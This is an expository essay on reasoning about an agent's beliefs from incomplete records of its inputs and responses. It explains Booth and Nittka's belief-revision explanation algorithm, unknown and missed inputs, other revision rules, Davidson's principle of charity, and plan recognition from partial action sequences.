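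The observer can test a conjecture about the agent's beliefs by adding its opposite to the record and running the algorithm again, which avoids checking infinitely many explanations one by one. To test whether the agent believed ψ after a certain input, the observer adds ψ to the non-beliefs in that entry. Any explanation of the altered record also explains the original record, and in it the agent does not believe ψ after that input. The algorithm always finds an explanation if there is one, so if it finds none, the agent must have believed ψ. To test a non-belief, the observer adds ψ to the beliefs instead. For beliefs held before the first input, the observer adds the entry (⊤, ⊤, ∅) to the front of the record and alters that entry.

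We can try this on the first two entries of Nadia's record, ⟨(p, r, ∅), (q, ⊤, {r})⟩, in which she expected Tom after hearing "Friday" but not after hearing "at Carla's". The record doesn't show whether she believed, before hearing about Carla's, that the dinner was somewhere else. If we conjecture that she did not, the record becomes ⟨(p, r, {¬q}), (q, ⊤, {r})⟩.

With N = ⊤, Nadia must hold the conditional belief p ⇒ r and must not hold p ⇒ ¬q or p ∧ q ⇒ r. The calculation of ρ then goes as follows:

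1. It starts with p → r. This would lead her from p ∧ q to r, which she must not believe, so we add ¬(p ∧ q).
2. Now p leads to ¬q, which our conjecture forbids, so we add ¬p.
3. The three statements together amount to ¬p. This rules out every situation that the conditionals are about, so all of them are exceptional and the sorting stops.

The leftmost element of ρ is ¬p, which is not a tautology, so it becomes the new core. Nadia would now reject "Friday", so hearing it has the same effect as hearing ¬p. Hearing both messages has the same effect as hearing q ∧ ¬p. She must therefore hold ¬p ⇒ r, but neither ¬p ⇒ ¬q nor q ∧ ¬p ⇒ r. The same three steps, with ¬p in place of p, now produce p. Adding p to the core ¬p gives a contradiction, so the algorithm reports that there is no explanation.

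So Nadia must have believed, before the second message, that the dinner was not at Carla's.

The observer can be certain of an opinion that isn't in the record, but not of whether Nadia believed the first thing she heard, that the dinner was on Friday. If we add p to the non-beliefs in the first entry of the original record, it can still be explained. Nadia may have had the core belief that the dinner was not on Friday, and assumed that it was somewhere other than Carla's and that Tom was coming.

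This standard is very demanding, because a single far-fetched explanation is enough to make a conclusion unsafe. Applying it also takes a lot of computation, since every conjecture needs a separate run of an algorithm that may take exponentially many rounds.

### Predicting what the agent will accept

The rational explanation predicts that the agent will reject any input that contradicts the weakest acceptable core and accept any other. The predicted rejections are certain because every acceptable core entails the weakest one, but the agent may also reject inputs it was predicted to accept, since its real core may be stronger. For example, the observer predicted that Petra would accept "not on Friday", but she may have been permanently convinced of the opposite.

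Even knowing everything the agent believed after each input may not solve this problem. Suppose an agent heard p, then q, then r, and the observer knows that it believed just p after the first input, just p ∧ q after the second, and just p ∧ q ∧ r after the third. The rational explanation has an empty list and the core ⊤, so it predicts that the agent would accept ¬p. But the core p fits this record equally well, and an agent with that core would never accept ¬p. None of the inputs contradicted p, so the observer can't tell whether the agent would have given it up.

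Knowing everything the agent believes limits how strong its core can be, because an agent always believes its core. Sébastien Konieczny suggested to Nittka and Booth that an observer might assume that the last belief in the record is complete. The real core must then be at least as strong as the weakest acceptable core and no stronger than that last belief. In the example, q can't be the core, because the agent didn't believe q after the first input. To be sure that the core is ⊤, the observer would need to know the agent's complete beliefs at different moments, and those beliefs would have to share no consequences except tautologies, as when an agent believes only p at one moment and only ¬p at a later one.

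Nittka and Booth conclude that "hardly any safe conclusions can be drawn", even under their strict assumptions. They attribute this to the problem itself, not to their method. That seems right for agents that mostly agree with what they hear. An observer learns more from an agent that gives something up, as Leo and Nadia did.

### If the agent follows a different rule

Even a safe conclusion can be wrong if the agent doesn't follow Booth and Nittka's rule. Many other rules assume that an agent ranks the possible situations by plausibility and believes whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. Lexicographic revision moves every situation in which a new input is true ahead of every situation in which it is false. Natural revision moves only the most plausible situations in which the input is true to the front and keeps the others in their existing order. Booth and Nittka's rule is lexicographic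 revision with a core belief added.

Either rule can be sensible. *Iterated belief revision* (Liberatore, 2025) describes a hunter who believes that a bird is red because a postman saw a red bird in a thicket. When the thicket turns out to have no bird in it, the hunter stops believing that the bird is red. A zoologist who has read that red birds are moving into the area has a reason to believe that the bird is red that doesn't depend on the postman.

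An observer who assumes the wrong rule may find no explanation, which at least serves as a warning. In an example adapted from Liberatore's *Revision by History* (2015), an agent believes that the dinner is on Friday. It hears that the dinner is at Carla's, then that Tom is coming, and accepts both. Then it hears that the dinner is not on Friday, and afterwards believes only that. Natural revision can explain this, since the agent may have accepted the news about Carla's and Tom only for a Friday dinner. Lexicographic revision cannot, because neither piece of news conflicts with the last input, so the agent would have kept both. Adding a core belief doesn't help, since Booth and Nittka's agents always have an opinion about anything they have heard. Their algorithm would therefore find no explanation, even though the agent was following a definite rule.

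In other cases there is no warning. Omar uses natural revision and starts with no opinions. He hears that the dinner is not on Friday, and then that it is on Friday or at Carla's. He now believes that it is at Carla's and not on Friday, as he would under lexicographic revision. But the two inputs produce different rankings under the two rules, as Liberatore (2025) points out in *Representing states in iterated belief revision*. If Omar next hears that the dinner is not at Carla's, he concludes that it is neither on Friday nor at Carla's, whereas under lexicographic revision he would conclude that it is on Friday after all.

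If the observer runs Booth and Nittka's algorithm on this record, it returns the core belief p → q, so Omar seems permanently convinced that a Friday dinner has to be at Carla's. The observer would therefore treat it as certain that he will reject "it is on Friday, but not at Carla's". But Omar will accept it, because he uses natural revision, which accepts every consistent input. The algorithm assumes the wrong revision rule, so it attributes to him a conviction he doesn't have.

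The rule also determines which inputs an observer can ignore. Liberatore (2024) shows in *Can we forget how we learned?* that the older of two lexicographic revisions makes no difference only if its input is a tautology, a contradiction, or equivalent to the newer input or its negation. For example, an agent that hears "not on Friday" and then "on Friday" ends up exactly as if it had heard only "on Friday".

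Under natural revision, a message can still affect an agent's beliefs after a later message contradicts it. Suppose an agent considers a Friday dinner at Carla's most plausible, followed by Friday elsewhere, another day at Carla's, and another day elsewhere. It hears "not on Friday", then "on Friday", and then that the dinner isn't both on Friday and at Carla's. It now believes that the dinner is at Carla's on another day. Without the first message, it would have believed that the dinner was on Friday somewhere else.

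Liberatore proves that lexicographic and natural revision can reverse the order of two situations but can't make them equally plausible if they weren't before, though other rules can. Liberatore's example is a person who thinks they are more likely to see a lunar eclipse in their lifetime than a solar one, and then gets a job that will take them to cities where both will happen. An observer who assumes lexicographic revision can't represent this person as now thinking the two equally likely. The observer has to suppose that the person still thinks the lunar eclipse more likely, or now thinks the solar one more likely.

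Nittka and Booth leave open whether an observer can find out which rule an agent uses. Some records aren't enough to identify the rule. Liberatore gives one that fits all four rules in *Revision by History*, because every input describes the situation completely and leaves the agent no choice about what to believe. Different combinations of rule and initial state can also produce the same record, much as different combinations of goals and limitations can produce the same actions. People may follow none of these rules. Liberatore cites experiments in which people gave too much weight to what they had learned early, whereas Booth and Nittka's agents favour the latest input.

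The conclusion that Nadia must already have believed the dinner was not at Carla's holds under all four of Liberatore's rules, as well as under Booth and Nittka's. Under each of them, an agent that hears something consistent with its beliefs adds it without giving up any existing belief, but Nadia gave up her belief about Tom.

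## Statements whose meaning the observer does not know

The conclusion about Nadia doesn't depend on what she stopped believing. Suppose Inês hears that the dinner is on Friday (p) and replies with a Portuguese sentence the observer doesn't understand. She then hears that the dinner is at Carla's (q). When somebody repeats the Portuguese sentence, she says she no longer believes it. The observer can conclude that after hearing p, Inês believed that the dinner was not at Carla's.

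Like Nadia, she would not have given up any of her beliefs on hearing news consistent with them, so she must have believed ¬q.

Nittka and Booth use the placeholder χ for content the observer doesn't know. Inês's record is ⟨(p, χ, ∅), (q, ⊤, {χ})⟩, which is informative only because χ occurs twice. An observer who couldn't tell whether the two Portuguese sentences were the same would have to write χ₁ in the first entry and χ₂ in the second. Inês might never have believed χ₂, so the observer couldn't conclude anything about Carla's.

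A placeholder can stand for all or part of an input, a belief or a non-belief. If the observer hears "the dinner is on Friday and" but misses the rest, the input is recorded as p ∧ χ, where p stands for the part heard and χ for the part missed. Nittka and Booth call a record with placeholders a parametrised observation. It has an entry for every input, and each placeholder has the same meaning throughout. To explain the record, we need an initial epistemic state and a meaning for each placeholder. These meanings may concern things that do not appear in the record.

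### Treating an unknown sentence as a new letter

The observer can't try every possible meaning. Nittka and Booth's method avoids this:

1. Replace each placeholder χᵢ with a new letter xᵢ, using the same letter wherever the placeholder recurs.
2. Run the usual algorithm on the resulting record, which gives a core belief N.
3. Keep only what N implies about the statements the observer understands. Call this N′.

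In symbols, Cn(N′) = Cn(N) ∩ L(o), where Cn(N) contains everything that follows from N and L(o) is the language of the known part of the record.

Nittka and Booth's Proposition 3.2 justifies the first step. If the record has an explanation when each χᵢ has some meaning φᵢ, then it also has one when each χᵢ is replaced by a new letter. This holds even though a new letter has no logical connection with p or q and the Portuguese sentence might have one, since it might mean "the dinner is at Carla's" or "the dinner isn't on Friday".

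The proof starts with the explanation that uses the meanings φᵢ and adds xᵢ ↔ φᵢ to its core belief for each placeholder xᵢ. The agent never gives up its core belief, so it always treats xᵢ exactly as it would treat φᵢ, and it keeps and skips the same statements as before. So if the algorithm finds no explanation with the placeholders, no translation of the unknown sentences would produce one.

We can try the method on an example from Nittka and Booth. Somebody tells Rui something in Portuguese (χ), and he believes it. He then hears that the dinner is on Friday (p), and comes to believe that it is at Carla's (q) and that the Portuguese sentence is false. The observer knows enough Portuguese to recognise "not". The record is ⟨(χ, χ, ∅), (p, q ∧ ¬χ, ∅)⟩, and replacing χ with x gives ⟨(x, x, ∅), (p, q ∧ ¬x, ∅)⟩.

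With N = ⊤, Rui must hold the conditional beliefs x ⇒ x and x ∧ p ⇒ q ∧ ¬x. The first is trivial, but the second is impossible for somebody who accepts both messages. As an if-then statement, the second is equivalent to p → ¬x, which becomes the new core. In the next round, hearing both messages has the same effect as hearing p ∧ ¬x, so Rui needs only the initial assumption (p ∧ ¬x) → q, and the algorithm stops.

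| Moment | Rui's beliefs | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | p → (q ∧ ¬x) | If it is on Friday, it is at Carla's and the sentence is false. |
| After the Portuguese sentence | x ∧ ¬p | The sentence is true and the dinner is not on Friday. |
| After "it is on Friday" | p ∧ q ∧ ¬x | It is on Friday and at Carla's, and the sentence is false. |

According to the second row, the Portuguese sentence led Rui to believe that the dinner was not on Friday. To test this conclusion, we add ¬p to the non-beliefs in the first entry and run the algorithm again. The first round now produces the core ¬x, and with this core Rui would reject the Portuguese sentence. But in the record he believed it, so the second round adds x to the core and produces a contradiction. The altered record therefore has no explanation, and by Proposition 3.2 no translation of the sentence would give it one, so we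 can safely conclude that Rui believed after hearing the sentence that the dinner was not on Friday, whatever the sentence means.

### What the core must contain under any translation

The algorithm's core for Rui, p → ¬x, makes him permanently convinced that the Portuguese sentence can't be true if the dinner is on Friday. But this core implies nothing about p and q alone, because every combination of them is compatible with it when x is false, so N′ is ⊤.

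Proposition 3.3 shows that N′ is always enough if we choose suitable translations. Suppose Rui's sentence means "Tom is ill and the dinner isn't on Friday". It now contradicts "Friday" by itself, so Rui needs no permanent conviction to connect the two. In symbols, we replace χ with x ∧ (p → ¬x), which is equivalent to x ∧ ¬p. We also add p → ¬x to Rui's initial list as its newest item, an ordinary assumption that he could give up. His beliefs then match those in the table at every stage.

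The general proof does the same with the whole calculated core N. Each unknown statement becomes xᵢ ∧ N, N also becomes the newest item in the initial list, and the agent's new core is N′. This works because the part of N about the new letters affects the agent's beliefs only when one of the unknown statements comes up, and each of those statements now includes that part.

Proposition 3.4 shows that every core acceptable under any translation entails N′, so no translation allows a weaker core. Suppose that N″ is acceptable when the placeholders mean φᵢ. By Proposition 3.2, N″ together with the dictionary entries xᵢ ↔ φᵢ is acceptable for the record with new letters, so it entails N and therefore N′. If N″ alone did not entail N′, there would be a situation in which N″ was true and N′ false. Neither statement mentions the new letters, so we could make each xᵢ true or false in that situation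 to match φᵢ. The dictionary entries would then also be true, so N″ and the entries together would not entail N′, which is a contradiction.

A record with unknown content therefore still has a single weakest acceptable core, and the agent will certainly reject any input that contradicts that core. In some records, the unknown content doesn't affect the core. For example, if Leo had said in Portuguese that Tom was coming, the calculation would have differed only in having x in place of r, and the core would have been the same.

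### How many new words an explanation needs

One new letter is enough to explain Rui's behaviour, even if the sentence he heard mentioned a dozen people and places that appear nowhere else in the record. By Proposition 3.2, the record with one letter per placeholder has an explanation whenever any translation does. The algorithm builds its explanation only from formulas in that record, so it never introduces further letters.

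Sometimes an explanation does need the new letter. Suppose an agent hears that the dinner is on Friday (p) and believes it, but has no idea whether a certain Portuguese sentence (χ) is true. The record is ⟨(p, p, {χ, ¬χ})⟩, and the observer understands only p. If p were the only letter, χ could mean only p, ¬p, a tautology or a contradiction. An agent that believes p has an opinion on all four, so χ must mean something that can't be expressed with p alone. If χ is translated as a new letter x, an agent with no initial beliefs would produce this record.

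If the observer translates everything into the known vocabulary, the weakest core may be N′ or something stronger, or there may be none. N′ is a safe minimum in each case, but the method doesn't show which case applies.

Nittka and Booth advise against looking for the best translation, because the conclusions depend heavily on which one the observer chooses. Even knowing everything the agent believes at the end may not help the observer work out what an unknown statement means. Suppose an agent hears p ∧ χ, where the observer doesn't understand χ, then hears ¬p, and the observer knows that the agent now believes only ¬p. The second message contradicts the first, so the agent skips the whole first message, and χ could have meant anything.

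### When the observer may have misheard

Elena hears that the dinner is at Carla's (q) and believes it. Somebody then tells her something else in a noisy bar, and afterwards she believes the dinner is not at Carla's. The observer thinks the second message was "it's on Friday" (p) and writes ⟨(q, q, ∅), (p, ¬q, ∅)⟩.

If the observer is sure of the second message, Recalcitrance requires Elena's core belief to include p → ¬q. This record has the same form as the one about Dana and the museum, where a missed message could remove the need for a core belief. Here no message is missing, but a misheard one could have the same effect. If the second message was really "it's not at Carla's", Elena believed what she heard, and the record requires no core belief.

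The observer can express this doubt by writing χ for the second message. The algorithm then returns the core x → ¬q, which implies nothing in the known vocabulary. If the observer heard "it's on Friday" followed by something indistinct, the input is p ∧ χ and the core is (p ∧ x) → ¬q. This core also implies nothing about p and q alone, because the indistinct part may have been "but not at Carla's".

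We can still conclude that Elena accepted the second message, because if she had rejected it, her beliefs would not have changed and she would still have believed that the dinner was at Carla's. We also know that the message and her core belief together ruled out Carla's. We can't tell from the record whether the message itself said that the dinner was somewhere else or Elena was already convinced of something that made the message incompatible with Carla's.

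### Agents that reinterpret what they hear

Booth and Nittka's agents take each message as it stands and either keep or skip all of it, but people are often more flexible. *Accommodative Belief Revision* (Eloranta, Hakli and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a listener who hears that Jaakko Kuusisto, a winner of the Sibelius violin contest, will play at a festival. The listener knows that Jaakko's brother Pekka won the contest. The speaker must have confused either the name or the prize, but the listener can still conclude that one of the brothers will play.

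In Eloranta and colleagues' model, the agent has some knowledge K that it never gives up, much like a core belief, and other beliefs that can change. When it receives a message A, it first revises A by K, which gives a new statement A ∗ K that agrees with K and stays as close as possible to A. It then revises its beliefs by A ∗ K. Eloranta and colleagues describe A ∗ K as an estimate of what the speaker would have said if the speaker had known everything the agent knows.

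The rule for rewriting determines what counts as close. Amy reports seeing a three-toed woodpecker with a red forehead and a red rump, and her listener knows that three-toed woodpeckers have neither. Eloranta and colleagues compare four existing rules. One changes as few basic statements as possible, so the listener concludes that Amy saw a bird with both red patches but was wrong about the species. Two others leave open whether she was wrong about the species or the colours. Under the fourth, the listener keeps only that she saw some kind of bird, and learns nothing if she did not state that separately from the species and colours.

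An observer who applies Booth and Nittka's algorithm to such an agent can be badly wrong about what it used to believe. Suppose a parent thinks that grandmother's vase is intact until a child says that a dinosaur has broken it. The parent now believes that the vase is broken but that no dinosaur broke it. With v for "the vase is broken" and d for "a dinosaur broke it", the record is ⟨(v ∧ d, v ∧ ¬d, ∅)⟩. The parent doesn't believe d, so an agent of Booth and Nittka's kind must have rejected the message. Rejecting a message changes none of that agent's beliefs, so it must have believed that the vase was broken before the child spoke. This conclusion holds under every explanation and therefore counts as safe, but it is false because the parent had thought the vase was intact.

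If the record also showed that the parent did not previously believe v, the algorithm would find no explanation. An observer who suspects that the parent reinterpreted the message can replace it with a placeholder χ, which stands for what the parent took the child to mean. Setting χ to v ∧ ¬d then explains the record without any core belief. But this discards the child's actual words, which limit how the parent could reasonably have understood the message.

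### Finding meanings and beliefs together

Elena's observer knew the combined effect of a message and a conviction but could not separate the two. The philosopher Donald Davidson studied the same problem for a whole language. His radical interpreter starts without knowing what a speaker's sentences mean or what the speaker believes. The interpreter can see only which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances.

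As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains, which sentences a person holds true depends both on what the sentences mean and on what the person believes, so the interpreter has too many unknowns. In an example Davidson took from his teacher W. V. Quine, a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai!" He might say this because "gavagai" means that there is a rabbit and he has seen one, or because it means that there is a cat and he has mistaken the rabbit for a cat.

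Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker reasons consistently, which lets her look for logical structure in his sentences. She also assumes that he believes what she would believe in his position, especially about things they can both see. Once she has assumed what he believes, she can work out what his sentences mean. If speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true when a rabbit is in view and not otherwise, she concludes that the sentence is true under just those conditions.

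Nittka and Booth's observer makes an assumption like the first, that the agent revises its beliefs by a fixed rule, but doesn't assume that those beliefs are true. So the observer can discover that Rui's sentence led him to rule out Friday, but can't translate the sentence. To translate it, the observer would also need to know what Rui could see when he used it, and to assume that he was usually right about what he saw.

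Even with both assumptions, the interpreter doesn't arrive at a single correct theory, because she can change her interpretation of one sentence and make up for it by changing others. Davidson compares choosing between equally good theories to choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, and holds that meaning is the structure the theories share. Similarly, a safe conclusion is what all the explanations of a record have in common.

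A common objection to charity is that it makes speakers right too often. Suppose a speaker points at a lifelike toy rabbit on the far side of a field and says "Gavagai!" An interpreter who tries to agree with him as much as possible has a reason to translate the word as "rabbit or toy rabbit", which makes his statement true. But he has probably mistaken the toy for a real rabbit, as anybody would at that distance.

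The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it misleading to describe charity as maximising agreement, though Davidson sometimes did so. It holds that the interpreter should attribute a false belief to the speaker if what she knows about him makes that more reasonable. Understood this way, charity comes close to the principle of humanity, which Richard Grandy proposed in 1973. Under that principle, according to MDWiki's *Principle of humanity*, the interpreter assumes that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to one another and to reality in some way, and attributes to him the attitudes she would have in his circumstances. She would have taken the toy for a rabbit too, so she can translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" and accept that he was wrong.

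The principle of humanity seems the better guide, because it allows for mistakes that the circumstances explain. But the interpreter has to know those circumstances, including what the speaker had already heard. Suppose Carla has moved the dinner from Friday to Saturday, and Rui says in Portuguese which day it is on. We should expect his sentence to mean "Saturday" if he knows about the change and "Friday" if nobody has told him. An interpreter who wrongly believes that Rui was told will mistranslate the sentence, and may then misunderstand him whenever he uses the same word again.

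The principle also assumes that the interpreter is a good model of the speaker. This is reasonable when the speaker is a person looking at a toy rabbit across a field, but less so when the speaker is an animal or a program, or even another person making sense of Amy's woodpecker.

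## Inputs the observer never saw

An observer who writes χ for a remark knows that somebody made one, but Ben's observer had no record of the text message about Carla being away. Nittka's *Reasoning About an Agent Based on Its Revision History with Missing Inputs* (2006) first extended the method to such messages, which Nittka and Booth call intermediate inputs. The possible explanations depend on how many messages the observer missed and when they arrived.

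### Why Ben's record needs a missed message

Without the text message, Ben's record is ⟨(p, q, ∅), (p, ¬q, ∅)⟩, where p stands for "the dinner is on Friday" and q for "the dinner is at Carla's". This record has no explanation, because the second p only adds another copy of p to his list. The old copy makes no difference whether he keeps or skips the new one, so his beliefs would be the same after each p, and he would have to believe both q and ¬q.

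To allow for a missed message, Nittka and Booth add the entry (χ, ⊤, ∅), which means that the agent received something unknown and the observer doesn't know how it reacted. The entry (χ, χ, ∅) would be too strong, because the observer would then be assuming that the agent believed the message. In Ben's case the only useful place for the new entry is between the two recorded ones. An earlier message would just be another item in his initial list, which the observer has to guess anyway, and a later one could not have affected what he said. If χ is the text message, p → ¬q, Ben needs no core belief.

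If Ben received exactly one message in between, we can also tell when he changed his mind. Suppose he accepted "Friday". If the missed message was incompatible with a Friday dinner, he would have skipped it on hearing "Friday" again and gone back to believing that the dinner was at Carla's. He didn't, so the message was compatible. He had therefore already combined it with "Friday", and the repetition changed nothing. If his core made him reject "Friday", the repetition had no effect either. Either way, he believed that the dinner was not at Carla's before he heard "Friday" again.

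This no longer follows if somebody told him first that the dinner wasn't on Friday, and then that a Friday dinner couldn't be at Carla's. He would then have had no opinion about Carla's until the second mention of Friday gave him one.

### Adding an entry in the middle

Booth and Nittka's weakest core can only stay the same or become stronger when the observer adds entries before or after the record, because every core that is acceptable for the longer record is also acceptable for the shorter one. If the extra entries are at the end, the observer can delete them, and any explanation of the longer record still accounts for the rest. If they are at the beginning, the observer can move their inputs to the agent's initial list, where they have the same effect. A longer record can therefore only rule cores out. The same is true of learning more about what the agent believed or didn't believe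 after a recorded input.

An entry in the middle is different, because the agent's later beliefs may depend on it and the observer can't move it to the beginning without changing the order of the messages. If p is "the museum is open" and q is "it is raining", Dana's record, ⟨(p, p, ∅), (q, ¬p, ∅)⟩, forces the core belief q → ¬p. If she also hears and believes between these two messages that the museum is closed, the added entry (¬p, ¬p, ∅) weakens the core to ⊤. Booth and Nittka say that the extra message is enough to "explain away" her final belief.

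The extra message doesn't have to be about the museum. Suppose Dana heard only that it was windy. The weakest core is now that the museum can't be open when it is both raining and windy, which is weaker than the original conviction about rain. Every additional thing she heard may have contributed to her change of mind.

Missing a message can mislead an observer even if the message no longer matters to the agent. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (2025) calls a revision redundant if removing it from the sequence would not change the agent's final state. Suppose Dana hears that the museum is closed and that it is raining, and then hears that the museum is open after all. The news that it was closed is now redundant, and she believes that the museum is open and that it is raining. But an observer who missed that news still thinks she is convinced that the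 museum never opens in the rain. When the observer hears that she believes the museum is open, the observer concludes that she no longer believes it is raining.

### If messages may have arrived at any time

An observer who often looked away may have missed any number of messages at any point. According to Nittka and Booth, it is enough to assume one missed message between each recorded input and the next. If some larger number of missed messages explains the record, then one in each gap also explains it, with the same core. Each assumed message combines everything still relevant that the agent had heard by then.

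The observer therefore puts a placeholder in each gap and treats it as an input with unknown content. The agent will certainly reject anything that contradicts the resulting core, no matter how many messages the observer missed.

When the observer has recorded only beliefs, and no non-beliefs, we can find this core without the algorithm. Suppose an entry has the agent hearing φ and then believing θ. If φ and θ are compatible given the core, somebody may simply have told the agent θ just beforehand. If they are incompatible, the agent must have rejected φ, so we add ¬φ to the core. We repeat this until the core stops changing. If the core then contradicts itself or one of the recorded beliefs, no number of missed messages can explain the record.

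Very few conclusions pass this test. We can no longer infer that Leo is convinced a Friday dinner can't be at Carla's, because somebody may have told him that the dinner wasn't on Friday. More generally, if every belief on the record is compatible with the message just before it, the record can be explained without any core belief. An agent that changed its mind at random after every message could still meet this condition, so finding such an explanation is hardly evidence that the agent is rational.

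An unseen input can also make our conclusions about ordinary beliefs wrong. Nadia expected Tom to come after hearing "Friday" but not after hearing "at Carla's", and we concluded that she already believed the dinner was somewhere else. But if somebody told her between the two messages that Tom wasn't coming, she may have had no opinion about whether it was at Carla's.

### If the observer knows where the gaps are

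Sometimes the observer knows when messages could have arrived. Suppose the observer talks to Jonas in two sessions and stays with him throughout each, but doesn't know who phoned him in between.

In the first session, Jonas hears that the dinner is on Friday (p), then that Tom is coming (r), and believes both. In the second, he hears that the dinner is at Carla's (q), and now believes that it isn't on Friday and that Tom isn't coming. He then hears again that the dinner is on Friday, and still believes that Tom isn't coming. His record is ⟨(p, p, ∅), (r, r, ∅), (q, ¬p ∧ ¬r, ∅), (p, ¬r, ∅)⟩.

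One caller might have told him, "It isn't on Friday and Tom isn't coming." This explains what he believes after hearing about Carla's, but not what he believes at the end. When he hears "Friday" again, he has to skip the caller's whole statement, including the part about Tom, and go back to his earlier belief that Tom is coming. If two callers had each told him one of these things, he would skip only the statement about Friday.

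| Moment | After one call | After two calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jonas hears "at Carla's" | at Carla's, not on Friday, Tom isn't coming | at Carla's, not on Friday, Tom isn't coming |
| Jonas hears "on Friday" again | at Carla's, on Friday, Tom is coming | at Carla's, on Friday, Tom isn't coming |

The table assumes that Jonas has no core belief. If he were permanently convinced that Tom won't be at a Friday dinner at Carla's, one call could explain the record. Every one-call explanation requires at least this conviction.

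If the observer had also looked away before the last message, one missed message in each gap would have been enough. The first caller could have said both things together, and somebody could have repeated the news about Tom later. But with only one gap, the observer may need to assume several missed messages in it.

Nittka and Booth claim that the observer never needs to assume more missed messages in a gap than there are recorded inputs after it. That means at most two for Jonas, and for a record with five inputs and gaps after the second and fourth, at most three in the first gap and one in the second. They state this without proof, but say it follows almost immediately from a proposition whose proof they sketch. According to the proposition, any series of messages followed by n known inputs can be replaced by a series of n messages without changing what the agent believes after each of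 those inputs. The argument needs more care when there are several gaps, because some of the inputs that follow a gap are themselves missed messages.

### Why the observer should assume the maximum

If Jonas may have had two calls, he may accept the news that Tom is coming to a Friday dinner at Carla's, but an observer who allows for only one call will conclude that he would reject it. Nittka and Booth prove that allowing for an extra message never makes the inferred core stronger.

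An observer who knows only that Jonas received at most two calls should assume two, because the extra call might have told him nothing. If a caller says only that the dinner is either on Friday or it isn't, Jonas's beliefs stay the same. Every explanation that works without the extra call therefore still works with it, and there may be new explanations with weaker cores.

### If the observer knows only how many

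Suppose that after Dana hears about the rain and decides that the museum is closed, she hears that the café is open and believes it. She then hears that it is Sunday and believes that the café is closed. The observer knows that she received at most one other message, but not when any such message arrived.

If the message came between the news about the museum and the news about the rain, it may have said that the museum was closed. In that case she must be convinced that the café doesn't open on Sundays, since nothing else explains why she changed her mind about the café. If the message came just before she heard that it was Sunday, it may have said that the café was closed, in which case she must be convinced that the museum doesn't open in the rain. If it came at any other time, she must be convinced of both.

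We can't tell which of these convictions she has, but she has at least one, so she would certainly reject a report that both places are open on a rainy Sunday.

Nittka and Booth's general method does the same thing. The observer lists every way of placing the maximum number of missed messages in the record, calculates a core for each, and joins these cores with "or". The agent's real core must entail the result. The result itself might not be an acceptable core, and in Dana's case it isn't. If she were convinced only that the two places are never both open on a rainy Sunday, one missed message would not explain both changes of mind.

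A conclusion about what the agent believed at some point is safe only if it is safe for every possible placement of the missed messages among the recorded inputs. With ten recorded inputs and up to three missed messages, there are 165 ways to distribute three messages among the nine gaps, and each needs its own calculation. If the observer may have missed at least as many messages as there are gaps, a single calculation with one message in each gap is enough.

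### What missed messages cannot excuse

An observer with a complete record would conclude from each kind of behaviour in this table that the agent broke Booth and Nittka's rule. Ben's case is the only one where that conclusion depends on the record being complete.

| Behaviour | Can missed messages explain it? |
| --- | --- |
| Hears the same message twice in a row and draws opposite conclusions | Yes, one is enough |
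| Believes ¬p on hearing p, and p on hearing ¬p | No |
| Disbelieves a message on hearing it, but believes it later | No |
| Has no opinion on something it has heard | No |

Messages the observer missed can change the agent's list but not its core, and only the core determines whether the agent accepts a new message. So the agent that believes the opposite of whatever it hears would still need a contradictory core, however many messages the observer missed.

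Half of this contrary behaviour is enough to cause the problem. An agent that disbelieves a message on arrival has to disbelieve it forever, so the observer can't explain the agent believing it later. If the parent who dismissed the story about lunch with King Gustav saw the news and came to believe the child, no message the observer missed could explain the record, even though the parent was sensible to change their mind.

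Once an agent has heard "Friday", it always has an opinion on whether Friday is right, whatever else it hears. Messages the observer missed can therefore explain why the agent now believes Friday is wrong, but not why it no longer has an opinion.

Other rules do allow this. Under what Liberatore calls very radical revision, the agent treats all the situations that a new message excludes as equally implausible. Suppose somebody with no initial opinions hears that the dinner is on Friday and believes it. She later hears that it isn't at Carla's, and now has no idea whether it is on Friday. If the observer missed nothing, very radical revision can't explain this either. But the observer may have missed a message in between, that the dinner was at Carla's on another day. After that message, she found every other possibility equally implausible, so when she learned that the dinner wasn't at Carla's,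 she had no reason to prefer Friday. An agent of Booth and Nittka's kind would have gone back to believing that the dinner was on Friday.

Even the verdicts that hold when the observer has missed messages show only that the agent did not follow a particular rule, and they depend on when the observer noted its response. Each recorded belief is supposed to be one that the agent held after the recorded input and before any other message arrived. Suppose the observer tells someone one morning that the dinner is on Friday, and at lunch she denies it. The next morning the observer tells her that it isn't on Friday, and at lunch she says that it is. She seems to believe the opposite of whatever she hears, but somebody may have corrected the observer's news before lunch on both days. If so, the record should list the corrections as separate inputs and attach her replies to them, and those replies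 can then be explained without assuming that she has a core belief.

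## Inferring goals from partly recorded actions

Observers often see what an agent does without learning what it believes. Neighbours who see Ben at a few points on his walk on Friday evening may wonder whether he is going to Carla's house or to the restaurant. Their record also has gaps, but an unrecorded action affects the inference differently from an unrecorded message.

### Goals with an optimal plan that fits

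In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) give the observer a description of the situation, the available actions with their costs, and a list of possible goals. A plan is a sequence of actions that achieves a goal, and it is optimal if no other plan for that goal costs less. The observer accepts a goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the recorded actions in order, with any number of other actions in between. A planning program can test this by checking whether the lowest-cost plan that fits the record costs no more than an optimal plan for that goal.

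Suppose Ben's town is a square grid and each block takes one unit of effort to walk. Carla's house is four blocks north of Ben's home. The restaurant is also four blocks from his home, two north and two east. A neighbour sees Ben one block north of his home. Nobody sees him again until he is one block west of the restaurant.

A four-block walk to the restaurant can pass both corners, so the restaurant remains a possible goal. The shortest walk to Carla's that passes both takes six blocks, two more than necessary, so the observer rules out Carla's.

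More sightings of Ben could not make Carla's a possible goal again. Any plan that fits a longer record also fits the shorter one, wherever the extra entries go, so extra sightings can only rule out more goals. With Booth and Nittka's agents, by contrast, an extra entry in the middle could remove the need for a core belief. But this result holds only for new information about Ben's actions. If roadworks had closed the street just beyond the first corner, Carla's would be a possible goal again, because the shortest walk there would be six blocks and one such walk passes both corners.

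Ramírez and Geffner tested how much a partial record of an agent's actions narrows down its goal. In one task, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of about twenty words. When the observer had 10% of the actions in an optimal plan, about ten words on average were still consistent with them. That number fell to fewer than four with 30% of the actions and to about two with half. The true word was always among those remaining, but only because the actions came from an optimal plan for it.

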